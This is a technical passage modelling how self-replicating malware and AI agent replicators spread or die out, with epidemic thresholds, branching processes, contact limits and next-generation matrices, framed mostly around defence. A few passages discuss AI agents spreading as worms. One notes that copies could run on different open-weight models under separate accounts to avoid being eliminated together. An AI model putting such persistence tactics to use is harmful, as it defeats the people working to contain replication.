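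Chakrabarti and colleagues had conjectured that 1/Λ would also be the threshold for SIR infections. Draief and colleagues showed that this is not true in general. In a ring, each node has two neighbours and Λ is 2. With q = 0.9, qΛ is 1.8, well above 1, but an outbreak in any large ring reaches only about 19 nodes on average, because it can advance only at its two ends and each advance fails one time in ten. Draief and colleagues also proved that the threshold does vanish for random power-law networks with exponents between 2 and 3. For any fixed q above zero, an outbreak in these networks reaches a constant fraction of the nodes on average, even if it starts from a single infected node, though many individual outbreaks may stay tiny.

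### Hubs that keep an infection alive

The SIS and SIR models differ most around hubs. An infected hub with k neighbours infects about βk/δ of them before someone cleans it, if β/δ is small. In the SIS model the hub is then susceptible again, and each infected neighbour has a chance of about β/δ of infecting it before being cleaned. The expected number of transmissions back to the hub is about k(β/δ)², which exceeds 1 if

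β/δ > 1/√k.

In the SIR model the removed hub cannot catch the infection again, so this cycle is impossible.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, argued that the largest hub and its neighbours can act as a lasting source of infection for the rest of the network. The SIS threshold would then vanish whenever the largest degree grows without limit, even if ⟨k²⟩ stays finite. They added that the degree-based formula is exact for networks whose links are constantly reshuffled, because a hub does not stay connected to the neighbours it has infected.

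Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, proved that the SIS threshold is zero on random power-law networks with any exponent above 3, where the degree-based formula gives a positive value. If all n nodes start infected, a positive fraction stays infected for a time that is almost exponential in n. For SIR infections on the same networks, they state that the threshold is positive if and only if the exponent is above 3, which agrees with the formula.

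The difference can be large at realistic sizes. In a random network of a million nodes with an exponent of 4 and a smallest degree of 2, the degree-based threshold is about 0.25. The largest hub has about 200 links, so its reinfection cycle can start at about 1/√200 ≈ 0.07. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes a similar effect when a single hub is added to an SIR model whose nodes are whole towns or social groups. The largest eigenvalue rises roughly with the square root of the hub's degree, and a large enough hub makes a shrinking outbreak grow. Because each node holds many people, a town can receive the infection repeatedly even though no individual catches it twice.

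The result for stars limits how far one hub can explain persistence, since an infection whose rate is only slightly above 1/√k soon dies out around it. In *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, Boguñá and colleagues (2013) proposed that hubs also reinfect one another through chains of ordinary nodes, so a hub that has lost the infection can regain it from a distant one. They concluded that the threshold vanishes in all random networks that have short paths between nodes and where the fraction of nodes with a given degree falls more slowly than exponentially as degree increases. Their argument relies on approximations, supported by simulations.

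Lee and colleagues, in *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"* (2013), objected that the infection might remain localized around scattered hubs, so the threshold for a network-wide infection could be positive. Boguñá and colleagues' *Reply to Lee et al.* (2014) answered that the infection is not confined to the hubs, because the nodes that carry it from one hub to another must also be infected. For random power-law networks, Chatterjee and Durrett's proof supports the reply. For the wider class of networks, the evidence for a vanishing threshold is the approximate argument and the simulations.

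### What "no threshold" means for a finite network

"No threshold" describes a series of ever larger networks. For any β/δ above zero, a large enough network in the series can sustain the infection for a very long time. A single finite network has a largest degree and therefore a finite Λ, and Ganesh and colleagues' theorem guarantees fast extinction when β/δ is below 1/Λ.

The effective threshold in a finite network can still be very low. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated it from the largest degree that a network of a given size is likely to contain. Their formulas give these approximate values for a smallest degree of 3:

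| Nodes | Exponent 2.5 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.072 |
| 1 million | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| 100 million | 0.0007 | 0.036 |
| Any number, all nodes with the same mean degree | 0.111 | 0.167 |

At an exponent of 3, the threshold falls slowly as the network grows, and with 100 million nodes it is still about a fifth of the value for equal degrees. At 2.5, it is more than 30 times lower than that value with only a million nodes. These are degree-based values, so they assume random wiring and leave out reinfection around a single hub. Practical limits on how many links a node can have may also keep the threshold higher. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues warn in their review that uneven degrees should not be ignored just because such a threshold exists.

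Chance eventually ends an SIS infection in any finite network, even above the threshold. In the simulations by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, however, the average survival time increased with network size and soon became too long to observe. An introduction can still fail when the threshold vanishes. Many simulated infections that began at one node died out almost at once, as many real viruses had.

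Faster removal still helps when the threshold is very low. In the network with 1% hubs and random links, doubling the removal rate δ so that β/δ falls from 0.01 to 0.005 brings the infection almost exactly to the threshold, and the endemic level falls from 1.5% to nearly zero. In an infinite scale-free network with an exponent of 3 and a smallest degree of 3, doubling δ so that β/δ falls from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the endemic level from about 6.5% to 0.25%, but no increase in δ brings it to zero. Defenders can also raise the threshold by protecting the hubs.

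All of these results assume that β is the same on every link, so a hub with 400 links causes infections 100 times as fast as a node with four. This is plausible for a virus that mails itself to everyone in an address book, but much less so for a replicator that can make only a fixed number of attempts per day, however many targets it can reach. If each infected host divides a total infection rate b equally among its links, the same matrix calculation gives a threshold of b = δ on every network, because each infected host causes at most b new infections a day whatever its degree. Hubs would still be infected more often, but they would no longer lower the threshold.

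## Why small introductions often die out by chance

When R is above 1, an infection grows on average, but the outbreak still ends if somebody cleans the first infected host before it infects another. The equations for s and i cannot show this, because in them the infected fraction can shrink forever without reaching zero. Brill, Silvestrin and Gonçalves (2026), in *Epidemic Extinction in a Continuous SIRS Model with Vaccination*, give an example with a population of 10,000 in which the infected fraction falls to the equivalent of less than one person and then climbs to a second peak. A real epidemic would probably have ended at the low point.

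### The branching process

A branching process counts whole individuals. In the simplest version, the Galton-Watson process, each infected host causes a random number of new infections and then drops out. Each host does this independently, with the same probabilities. Francis Galton studied the problem in the nineteenth century to work out how often aristocratic surnames die out. The process suits the start of an outbreak, when infected hosts are too few to compete for the same targets.

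Let p_j be the probability that an infected host causes j new infections. The generating function of these probabilities is

G(s) = p_0 + p_1·s + p_2·s² + …

Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one host eventually dies out. If that host infects j others, the outbreak dies out only if all j of the new lines do, which has probability q^j. Averaging over j gives

q = G(q).

The value q = 1 always solves this equation because the probabilities add up to 1, but there may be other solutions. To find which one is the extinction probability, let q_n be the probability that the outbreak is over by generation n. Then q_0 = 0 and q_(n+1) = G(q_n). Since G increases with s, these values increase from zero and converge to the smallest non-negative solution, which is the extinction probability. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* states the same result.

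The slope of G at s = 1 is R, the average number of new infections caused by each infected host. The curve bends upwards, so if R is above 1, the equation G(s) = s has a second solution below 1, and the outbreak has some chance of surviving. If R is 1 or less, extinction is certain, except in the artificial case where every host infects exactly one other.

### Three outbreaks with the same R

The extinction probability depends on the whole distribution of new infections as well as on its average. In the constant-rate model of the earlier sections, an infected host's next event is a new infection with probability β/(β + δ) and removal otherwise. The number of infections it causes then follows a geometric distribution, with G(s) = 1/(1 + R(1 − s)), and the smaller solution is

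q = 1/R.

At R = 2, half of all outbreaks that start from one copy die out, usually within a few generations. The probability that an outbreak has ended is 0.33 after one generation and 0.48 after four.

If every host is equally infectious for the same length of time, the number of hosts each one infects follows a Poisson distribution instead, and q = e^(−R(1 − q)). This is the final-size equation with q in place of 1 − z. At R = 2, an SIR outbreak reaches 80% of hosts, so an outbreak from a single copy has a 20% chance of dying out.

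Hosts can also differ widely in how many others they infect. A common model for this is the negative binomial distribution, with

G(s) = (1 + (R/k)(1 − s))^(−k).

The dispersion parameter k measures how evenly infections are spread across the hosts that cause them. A value of 1 gives the geometric distribution, very large values approach the Poisson, and values near zero mean that a few hosts cause most infections. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, 74% of infected hosts infect nobody, while the 6% that infect ten or more cause about 69% of all infections. An outbreak that starts from one infected host then has an extinction probability of 0.89.

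| Distribution of new infections, R = 2 | Hosts that infect nobody | Extinction from one copy | Extinction from ten independent copies | Copies needed for a 95% chance that at least one line survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 0.20 | about 1 in 8 million | 2 |
| Geometric | 33% | 0.50 | about 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 74% | 0.89 | 0.31 | 26 |

Ten independent introductions all fail with probability q^10. Ten failures in a row would nearly rule out an R of 2 under the first two distributions, but under the third they would happen with probability just under 1/3. A low R also makes ten failures more likely. With constant rates and R = 1.1, one copy dies out with probability 0.91 and all ten with probability 0.39.

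Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, examined contact-tracing data for eight directly transmitted diseases and found that infectiousness often varied greatly between people. For SARS in Singapore they estimated k at 0.16, which at R = 2 would give an extinction probability of 0.84. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* cites early modelling studies that estimated a similar k for the COVID-19 virus. These values don't apply to software, where k depends partly on how many machines or colleagues each host can reach. The hubs of a scale-free network would lower k, since an introduction at random usually lands on a node with few links.

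Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also concluded that uneven transmission makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive. At R = 2, the average number of infections in generation n is 2^n in all three cases, including outbreaks that die out. Only 11% of outbreaks survive in the most uneven case, so the survivors must average about nine times 2^n infections, compared with twice 2^n in the geometric case. Estimates of R from the first weeks of a large outbreak will therefore tend to be too high if nobody recorded the outbreaks that died out.

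### A steady trickle below the threshold

When R is below 1, every introduction eventually dies out, but it may cause further infections first. At R = 0.8, the formula 1/(1 − R) used for the IBM incidents gives an average of five infections per introduction, counting the first. The total varies widely, with a standard deviation of 10 if new infections follow a Poisson distribution and 30 if they follow a negative binomial with k = 0.1. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* likewise notes that uneven transmission of a disease can cause a large outbreak even when R is below 1.

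A steady source can keep such an infection present indefinitely. Take the earlier illustration with β = 0.4 and δ = 0.5 a day, and suppose that one infected host arrives from outside each day. Each arrival leads to five infections that last two days each, so on average ten hosts are infected at any time. In the constant-rate model, the population is free of infection only about 2% of the time. In general, c arrivals a day sustain an average of

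c/(δ − β)

infected hosts. Twice as many arrivals would mean twice as many infected hosts, with no change in R.

To tell whether a population sustains itself, researchers therefore have to trace infections to their origin as well as count infected hosts. IBM's researchers did this when they counted incidents and their sizes separately. This matters for defence because closing the source ends an infection below the threshold but has little effect on an established one above it.

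Repeated introductions also give a replicator more chances to change. Suppose one in 1,000 infected hosts produces a modified version with R = 2, and each of these new lines has a 50% chance of surviving. If each introduction leads to five infections, 1,000 introductions would produce 2.5 surviving modified lines on average, even though the original never crossed the threshold.

### Containing a worm by limiting its contacts

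In 2005, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, turned the condition for certain extinction into a defence. They considered worms that pick Internet addresses at random. If V of the 2^32 possible addresses (about 4.3 billion) belong to vulnerable hosts, each attempt finds one with probability p = V/2^32. A host that may contact at most M different addresses before somebody checks and cleans it causes at most Mp infections on average. Extinction is therefore certain if

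M ≤ 1/p.

The limit is 11,930 addresses for Code Red, a July 2001 worm with about 360,000 vulnerable hosts. It is 35,791 addresses for Slammer, with an assumed 120,000 vulnerable hosts.

A worm that is certain to die out could still infect most hosts first, so Sellke and colleagues also calculated the total number infected. With ten infected hosts at the start and a limit of 10,000 contacts, Code Red would infect about 60 hosts on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. The total would stay below 360 hosts, or 0.1% of the vulnerable ones, with probability 0.99. A limit of 5,000 would hold the total to 27 hosts with probability 0.95. The distribution of totals from 1,000 simulated outbreaks at the higher limit closely matched the theory.

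The limit applies to the total number of contacts over weeks, whatever their speed. A worm that scans slowly to avoid detection gains time but doesn't infect more machines from each host. The limit also seems tolerable for ordinary users. In a 30-day record of 1,645 hosts at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

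The scheme depends on enforcing the limit on nearly every vulnerable host. If a limit of 10,000 contacts were not enforced on 10% of hosts, and those hosts made ten times as many, the average for Code Red would rise from 0.84 infections per host to 1.6, well above the threshold of 1. Defenders must also know p before the outbreak to set the limit, which would be only about 430 addresses for a flaw shared by ten million hosts. Sellke and colleagues left worms that favour certain parts of the address space to later work. A replicator that selects promising targets, as an AI agent might, would need a much tighter limit. If one contact in 20 succeeded, extinction would be certain only with 20 contacts or fewer.

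### How long an established infection lasts

Once an infection above the threshold has spread to many hosts, it is no longer at risk of early fade-out. But every SIS infection among a finite number of hosts, N, eventually dies out by chance, because at any level of infection there is some probability, however small, that every infected host recovers before passing the infection on.

Clancy and Tjia (2017), in *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models*, compare several estimates of the expected time. For R above 1 and large N, starting from the endemic state, the established result is

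T ≈ (1/δ) · √(2π/N) · R/(R − 1)² · e^(N(ln R − 1 + 1/R)).

The exponential term soon dominates as the number of hosts grows. If infections last ten days on average and R is 2, the formula gives an average survival time of about a year and a half for 20 hosts, 300 years for 50 hosts and three million years for 100. When R is closer to the threshold, an infection needs more hosts to last. At R = 1.1, it survives for roughly 20 years among 1,000 hosts, but among 10,000 it would survive for longer than the universe has existed. *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020) finds that survival time also grows exponentially with the number of hosts in a model that advances in fixed time steps.

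Clancy and Tjia also warn against a common shortcut that replaces the random process with a bell-shaped distribution around the endemic level. The shortcut describes ordinary fluctuations well, but not the extreme ones that cause extinction. At R = 2, it gives a survival time that grows exponentially with exponent 0.25N, while the correct exponent is 0.19N. The factors multiplying the exponential are also different, and with both errors combined, the shortcut overestimates the survival time about 10,000-fold for 100 hosts.

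At and below the threshold, a large host population does little to delay extinction. Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013), in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, summarize how the expected time to extinction grows with the number of hosts, N, when an infection starts out widespread. It grows exponentially with N when R is above 1, like √N when R is exactly 1, and like the logarithm of N when R is below 1. For a million infected hosts, R = 0.8 and ten-day infections, their formula gives about 560 days. This is within the 740-day limit that Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley's theorem sets for any network with the same ratio.

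The end of such a decline is hard to date because the number of infected hosts fluctuates when few remain, instead of following the smooth curve. In this example, the extinction date has a standard deviation of about 64 days. Brightwell and colleagues show that smooth curves were also a poor fit for the last stages of smallpox, polio and the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone. A brief rise when only a handful of infections remain is therefore weak evidence that R has gone back above 1.

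### When identical copies fail together

These calculations assume that infected hosts live and die independently, but copies of one AI agent may not. They may share a flaw that stops them all in the same situation, and a defender who learns to recognize one copy can recognize the others. If they all reach their model through the same company account, closing that account removes them all at once.

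Introducing more copies reduces the risk of extinction less when the copies share a weakness. Suppose that one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, as in the geometric case at R = 2, and that 20 percentage points of this come from the chance of a flaw that would end every copy's line. The probability that ten copies all die out is then just over 20%, about 200 times what it would be if the copies were independent. With a thousand copies, it would still be about 20%. Ten failures would also be weaker evidence about R, because one flaw could explain them all.

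Conditions that vary over time can also make extinction certain, even when the average R is above 1. *Branching Random Walks in Space-Time Random Environment* (2009) describes the Smith-Wilkinson process, in which each generation's conditions are set by chance and shared by all its individuals. Whether the population can survive depends on the average logarithm of R, the expected number of offspring per individual, which *On the survival of a class of subcritical branching processes* (2013) also uses to classify such processes. Suppose R is 4 in half of all generations and 0.2 in the other half. Its average is 2.1, but a good and a bad generation together multiply the population by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so it eventually dies out.

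Fluctuations and catastrophes that affect a whole population at once also remove much of the protection that large size gives against extinction. Ecologists have long distinguished these shared shocks from chance in individual lives, as in Lande (1993), *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*. Under shared shocks, survival time may grow only as a power of population size. *Large population asymptotics for a multitype stochastic SIS epidemic model* (2021) proves that it can grow this slowly in an SIS model that switches at random between better and worse conditions.

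An invented example shows why. Defenders start a removal campaign about once a year, and each lasts 30 days on average, with exponentially distributed lengths. The number of copies shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a day during a campaign and recovers fully between campaigns. Eliminating 1,000 copies takes about 69 days, and one campaign in ten lasts that long. Eliminating a million takes about 138 days, and one campaign in 100 lasts that long. The expected survival times are therefore about ten years and 100 years, so a population 1,000 times as large lasts only ten times as long. If events that removed every copy at once came every ten years on average, expected survival could not exceed ten years for a population of any size.

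Dependence can also help the copies. If one finds a way past a defence and tells the others, its success makes theirs more likely. Copies could reduce their shared weaknesses by running on different open-weight models under separate accounts, which would bring them closer to the independent case and make them harder to eliminate together.

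## Populations spread over several kinds of host

When all hosts are alike, R is the infection rate multiplied by the average infected lifetime. When hosts differ, there is no single infection rate, and the average number of infections caused must be weighted by each host type's share of new infections, which can differ from its share of machines. In a hypothetical example, an infected server causes 2.6 new infections over its infected lifetime, and an infected small device, such as a camera or a router, causes 0.5. If a third of new infections land on servers, the average infection causes 1/3 × 2.6 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1.2 more, and the replicator spreads. If servers make up 10% of all machines, weighting by share of machines would instead give 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.71, wrongly implying that the replicator will die out.

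*The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* warns that averaging over the population generally fails when the hosts most likely to become infected also cause the most infections. Hubs in a scale-free network have both properties, which is why they lower the epidemic threshold.

### The next-generation matrix

Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, solved the problem by counting infections separately for each pair of host types. In the next-generation matrix, K, the entry k_ij is the average number of type-i hosts that one infected type-j host infects over its lifetime, when nearly all other hosts are uninfected. If it infects them at the rate β_ij, and defenders remove type-j hosts at the rate δ_j, then

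k_ij = β_ij/δ_j.

These invented rates produce the totals of 2.6 and 0.5:

| | Caused by one infected server | Caused by one infected device |
|---|---|---|
| New infected servers | 0.06 a day for 10 days = 0.6 | 0.06 a day for 5 days = 0.3 |
| New infected devices | 0.2 a day for 10 days = 2.0 | 0.04 a day for 5 days = 0.2 |

Only the servers can run an AI model, but an infected device can still spread the replicator by sending its requests to a model on an infected server. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that does this.

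Multiplying the numbers of infected servers and devices by K gives the expected numbers in the next generation. Repeating this shows how the outbreak develops:

| Generation | Servers + devices, starting from one server | Servers + devices, starting from one device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 + 2.00 = 2.60 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.96 + 1.60 = 2.56 | 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.06 + 2.24 = 3.30 | 0.34 + 0.61 = 0.94 |
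| 4 | 1.31 + 2.56 = 3.87 | 0.38 + 0.79 = 1.18 |

The first few generations depend heavily on where the replicator starts. After that, both outbreaks approach a mixture of two infected devices per infected server, and each generation is about 1.2 times as large as the one before. Diekmann and colleagues define R as this long-run factor, which is the spectral radius of K. For the server-and-device matrix, the eigenvalues solve

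λ² − 0.8λ − 0.48 = 0,

which gives 1.2 and −0.4, so R = 1.2. Averaging over the long-run mixture gives the same number: (2.6 + 2 × 0.5)/3 = 1.2.

Van den Driessche and Watmough (2002), in *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, gave a general recipe that also covers infections with several stages. One matrix, F, contains the rates of new infection, and another, V, contains all other movements into and out of the infected states. The next-generation matrix is then

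K = FV⁻¹.

The entries of V⁻¹ are the average times an infected host spends in each state. In the server-and-device example, V contains only the two removal rates, so multiplying by V⁻¹ divides each column of F by the corresponding removal rate.

Van den Driessche and Watmough proved that the threshold is still R = 1 in these more general models. The growth rate in real time is the largest eigenvalue of F − V. In the example it is 0.025 a day, which gives a doubling time of about 28 days.

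The value of R that the recipe gives depends on what counts as a new infection. The two mathematicians illustrate this with a tuberculosis model in which treatment sometimes fails. In a software version, copies might lie dormant at first. Suppose that 80% of dormant copies become active, half of active copies return to dormancy after a failed clean-up, and each active spell causes 0.9 new infections on average. A new copy then has an average of 0.8/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.33 active spells, and R is 1.2. Counting each failed clean-up as a new infection would give 1.12 instead. Both values cross 1 under the same conditions, but only the first is the average number of hosts that each infected host infects. Published values of R for different malware may therefore not be comparable.

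Van den Driessche and Watmough also found that some models have an endemic state even when R is below 1. For example, suppose stolen passwords make cleaned machines easier to infect than untouched ones, so that R is 0.8 among untouched machines and 1.5 among cleaned ones. An infection that starts on a few machines in an untouched population dies out, but it grows once more than 29% of the susceptible machines have been infected before.

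### Types that decline alone but grow together

Neither type in the example could sustain the infection by itself. An infected server leads to only 0.6 further servers and an infected device to only 0.2 further devices, so the growth comes from infections that pass between the two types.

Diekmann and colleagues analyse this situation by grouping each unbroken chain of infections within one type into a "clan". One infected server starts a clan of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 servers on average, including itself. Those servers infect 5 devices, each of which starts a clan of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 devices. The resulting 6.25 devices infect 6.25 × 0.3 ≈ 1.9 servers, and each of these starts a new server clan. Since each server clan leads to more than one other, the infection grows. In general, two types that each decline alone grow together if

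k₁₂k₂₁ > (1 − k₁₁)(1 − k₂₂).

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents, also with invented numbers. One class can write to shared memory or send messages, and the other is more isolated but reads some of what the first class produces. The reproduction numbers within the classes are 0.75 and 0.45, but R for the two classes together is 1.09. Isolating messages, quarantining imported material and removing infected agents faster reduce it to 0.38 without bringing any entry of the matrix to zero.

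Blocking one direction completely would also be enough. If devices could not infect servers, the joint R would be 0.6, no matter how many devices each server infected. A single infected server might still lead to many infected devices, but the outbreak would eventually end.

### How much protection each type needs

With R = 1.2, preventing a fraction 1 − 1/1.2, or 17%, of all infections would stop growth. But defenders may be able to protect only one type of host. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003), in *A new method for estimating the effort required*, introduced a threshold quantity for this case, now known as the type reproduction number, T. For servers, it is the average number of servers that one infected server infects, either directly or through a chain of devices. *Structure of epidemic models* gives the formula for two types:

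T₁ = k₁₁ + k₁₂k₂₁/(1 − k₂₂).

In the example, one infected server infects 0.6 servers directly. It also infects 2.0 devices, which infect other devices and bring the total to 2.5. These 2.5 devices infect 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 servers, so T = 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 for servers. The same calculation for devices gives 0.2 + 0.6/0.4 = 1.7.

Preventing a fraction 1 − 1/T of a type's infections lowers the joint R to 1. Defenders could therefore end growth by preventing just over 26% of server infections or 41% of device infections. Removing infected servers 1.35 times as fast would also work, because it cuts both entries in the server column by 26%.

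Protecting the smaller percentage can still take more work, since the two groups may differ in size. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, a study of human epidemics, therefore multiplies 1 − 1/T by the group's share of the population. Among 1,000 machines, 100 of them servers, defenders would need to protect 26 servers or 371 devices, chosen at random within each group. Protecting servers would be cheaper unless each server cost more than 14 times as much to protect as each device.

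The method fails if the other type can sustain the infection alone. If each infected device infected 1.1 other devices on average, the replicator would keep spreading even if every server were immune. Roberts and Heesterbeek also proposed using T to identify such reservoirs of infection.

### Malware models with several platforms

*Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* (2009) gives the clearest published threshold for a platform. A phone virus could infect only the operating system it was written for, so the matrix for several systems has no entries linking one to another. The study used data on mobile phone users to simulate viruses that spread by Bluetooth to nearby phones or by multimedia message to a user's contacts. The threshold for message-borne viruses was a market share of 9.5%. Symbian, the largest smartphone system of the time, ran on about 3.2% of all phones,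 so its users were too scattered for such a virus to cause a large outbreak. Bluetooth viruses could still reach every susceptible phone, but at a market share of 1% this took several months.

A virus that could infect two systems would be limited by their combined share. Two systems with a 6% share each are below the threshold separately but above it together, provided that their users are similarly spread among all phone owners.

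Some models also include devices that the malware does not target. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) describes one by Guillén and del Rey (2018), in which iPhones, for example, are carriers of Android malware. Guillén and del Rey used R to compare control measures. Whether carriers affect R depends on whether they pass the malware on, since a host type that infects nobody has only zeros in its column of the next-generation matrix.

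In *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006) grouped hosts by location instead of operating system. Over six months they observed dozens of botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's control) with millions of victims in total. Activity rose and fell over the day, probably because people switched their computers off at night. Some botnets were also concentrated in particular regions. Their model therefore varies the number of vulnerable computers online by region and hour, so that defenders can compare how fast different botnets spread.

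Other work uses the matrix method without distinguishing platforms. For example, *Internet malware propagation* (2026) derives its threshold from FV⁻¹ for a single kind of device whose infection has several stages. Filling in a matrix for several kinds of host requires knowing which kind each infection came from and which kind it reached, and incident records often lack this information.

### What researchers could measure for AI replicators

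Each matrix entry is the product of three quantities: the number of attempts an infected host makes per day on a given type, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the number of days the host stays infected. Laboratory experiments can measure the chance of success by starting copies on one type of host and giving them targets of another type. The number of attempts depends on which machines can reach each other, and how long a host stays infected depends on the defenders, so estimates of both need evidence from real networks.

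The choice of starting host can distort a short experiment. In the server-and-device example, counting one generation of new infections would give 2.6 if the experiment started on a server and 0.5 if it started on a device. Neither number is R, and the second is below the threshold of 1 even though R is above it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a reproduction number for each AI model it tested, but modeling a population of agents that run different models requires a number for every pair of models.

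An error in one entry can matter much more than the same error in another. Changing one entry at a time by 0.2 in either direction gives:

| Entry | Range tested | Resulting R |
|---|---|---|
| Servers infected by one server | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.08 to 1.33 |
| Servers infected by one device | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.89 to 1.42 |
| Devices infected by one server | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.16 to 1.24 |
| Devices infected by one device | 0.0 to 0.4 | 1.13 to 1.28 |

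Within these ranges, only the number of servers each device infects determines whether the population grows or declines. Researchers with limited time should measure that number first, but it is small and therefore hard to estimate. Suppose they follow ten infected devices until removal and see no server infections. If such infections follow a Poisson distribution, an average of 0.3 per device would still produce this result 5% of the time, so the observation is compatible with any R from 0.6 to 1.2. To rule out an R above 1 with the same confidence, they would have to follow 19 devices without seeing a server infection, and more if a few devices caused most of the infections.

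An error that changes every entry by the same proportion changes R by that proportion too. If infected lifetimes are 20% shorter than assumed for both types, every entry falls by 20% and R falls from 1.2 to 0.96.

The matrix also assumes that infected hosts act independently, which is doubtful for devices that depend on a model running elsewhere. If defenders remove the last infected server, and the devices have no other model to use, both entries in the device column drop to zero. Small outbreaks would therefore die out more often than the matrix predicts. In a large outbreak, the servers might have too little capacity to answer every device, which would also reduce those entries.

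### Rebuilding the matrix when conditions change

A next-generation matrix describes a population under fixed conditions. As hosts become infected or immune, fewer attempts succeed, so each row must be multiplied by the fraction of that host type still susceptible. If 30% of the servers in the example become immune, the entries in the server row fall to 0.42 and 0.21, and R falls to 0.97. Diekmann and colleagues note that in an endemic state, the matrix rebuilt for the remaining susceptible hosts must have a spectral radius of exactly 1.

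Hosts can also change type. *Rabies Vaccination Targets for Stray Dog Populations* assumes that dogs stay in one category, such as stray or confined, for life, though it notes that some do not. DeJong, Diekmann and Heesterbeek (1994), in *The Computation of R(0) for Discrete-time Epidemic Models with Dynamic Heterogeneity*, gave a method for computing R(0) when animals move between stables at fixed intervals. Similarly, an account whose owner buys more computing power might move from the category of devices that need a remote model to that of servers that can run one.

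If the rates change between generations, averaging them can give the wrong answer. Suppose conditions alternate between two kinds of generation. In the first, each infected server infects four devices and devices infect nothing. In the second, each infected device infects 0.5 servers and servers infect nothing. If either condition lasted, the infection would die out within two generations, so each matrix has an R of zero. The average of the two matrices has an R of 0.71. But if the replicator starts on a server just before a generation of the first kind, one server leads to four devices and then to two servers. The infection doubles every two generations, growing by an average factor of 1.41 per generation. If it starts on a server one generation later, it dies out immediately.

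When conditions repeat regularly, as in the daily cycle of Dagon and colleagues' botnets, modellers can make the time of infection part of a host's type, so that a server infected in the morning and one infected at night have separate columns in the matrix. A permanent change, such as a new patch or a more capable AI model, requires new rates and a new matrix. Hosts infected before the change spend part of their infected lifetime under each set of rates, so neither matrix alone predicts how many infections they cause.

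## Whether the Internet and other host networks are scale-free

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's explanation for rare but persistent viruses requires a network in which a few nodes have very many links. They relied on measurements of the Internet and assumed that email contacts were just as unevenly distributed. Network scientists have since disputed the measurements, the statistical tests and the meaning of "scale-free". It is also unclear whether replicators spread along the links measured.

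### The case for a power law

The Internet consists of separately run networks called domains or autonomous systems. In *On Power-Law Relationships of the Internet Topology*, Faloutsos, Faloutsos and Faloutsos (1999) used routing tables to map the links between domains on three dates from November 1997 to December 1998. On logarithmic scales, their plots of the number of domains with each degree were close to straight lines, as expected for a power law. The exponents were 2.15, 2.16 and 2.20, although the number of domains grew by 45% over the period. A 1995 map of 3,888 routers, the machines that forward data, had an exponent of 2.48. All four exponents are between 2 and 3, the range in which the degree-based threshold approaches zero as a network grows.

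These fits left out the best-connected nodes, which make up less than 2% of all nodes but contribute much of the mean squared degree. Faloutsos and colleagues included them in a second fit, in which the node with the r-th highest degree has a degree proportional to r^(−ρ). The number of nodes with a degree of at least k is then proportional to k^(−1/ρ), so the power-law exponent should be 1 + 1/ρ. For the domain maps, ρ was 0.81, 0.82 and 0.74, which gives exponents of 2.23, 2.22 and 2.35, close to those from the first fits. For the routers, ρ was 0.48, which gives 3.1 instead of 2.48. One router estimate is above 3 and the other below it, so the router data don't show whether the threshold would vanish.

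In 1999 Barabási and Albert proposed a reason for power-law degrees. In their model, a network grows one node at a time, and new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, a rule called preferential attachment. Suppose each new node makes m links, choosing existing nodes with probability proportional to their degree. After t nodes have joined, the network has about 2mt link ends, so a node with degree k gains

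m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t)

links per step on average. A node that joined at time t₀ therefore has about m√(t/t₀) links at time t. Its degree exceeds k if it joined before tm²/k², which is true of a fraction m²/k² of all nodes. The fraction with degree k is then about 2m²/k³, a power law with exponent 3.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani grew their simulated networks in this way. The exponent is higher than the 2.2 found in the domain maps, but variants of the rule can produce lower values. A power law is weak evidence for preferential attachment because, as Broido and Clauset point out in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), other mechanisms can produce one.

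### Maps that miss links

Router maps usually come from traceroute, a tool that lists the routers on the path from one computer to another. Researchers run it from a few computers to many destinations and combine the paths. *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements* (Lakhina, Byers and colleagues, 2002) simulated this on a network of 100,000 nodes with random links and an average degree of 15. Degrees in such a network vary little, but the paths from one source to 1,000 destinations formed a map whose degrees looked like a power law. Maps from five or ten sources also had degree distributions with misleadingly long tails.

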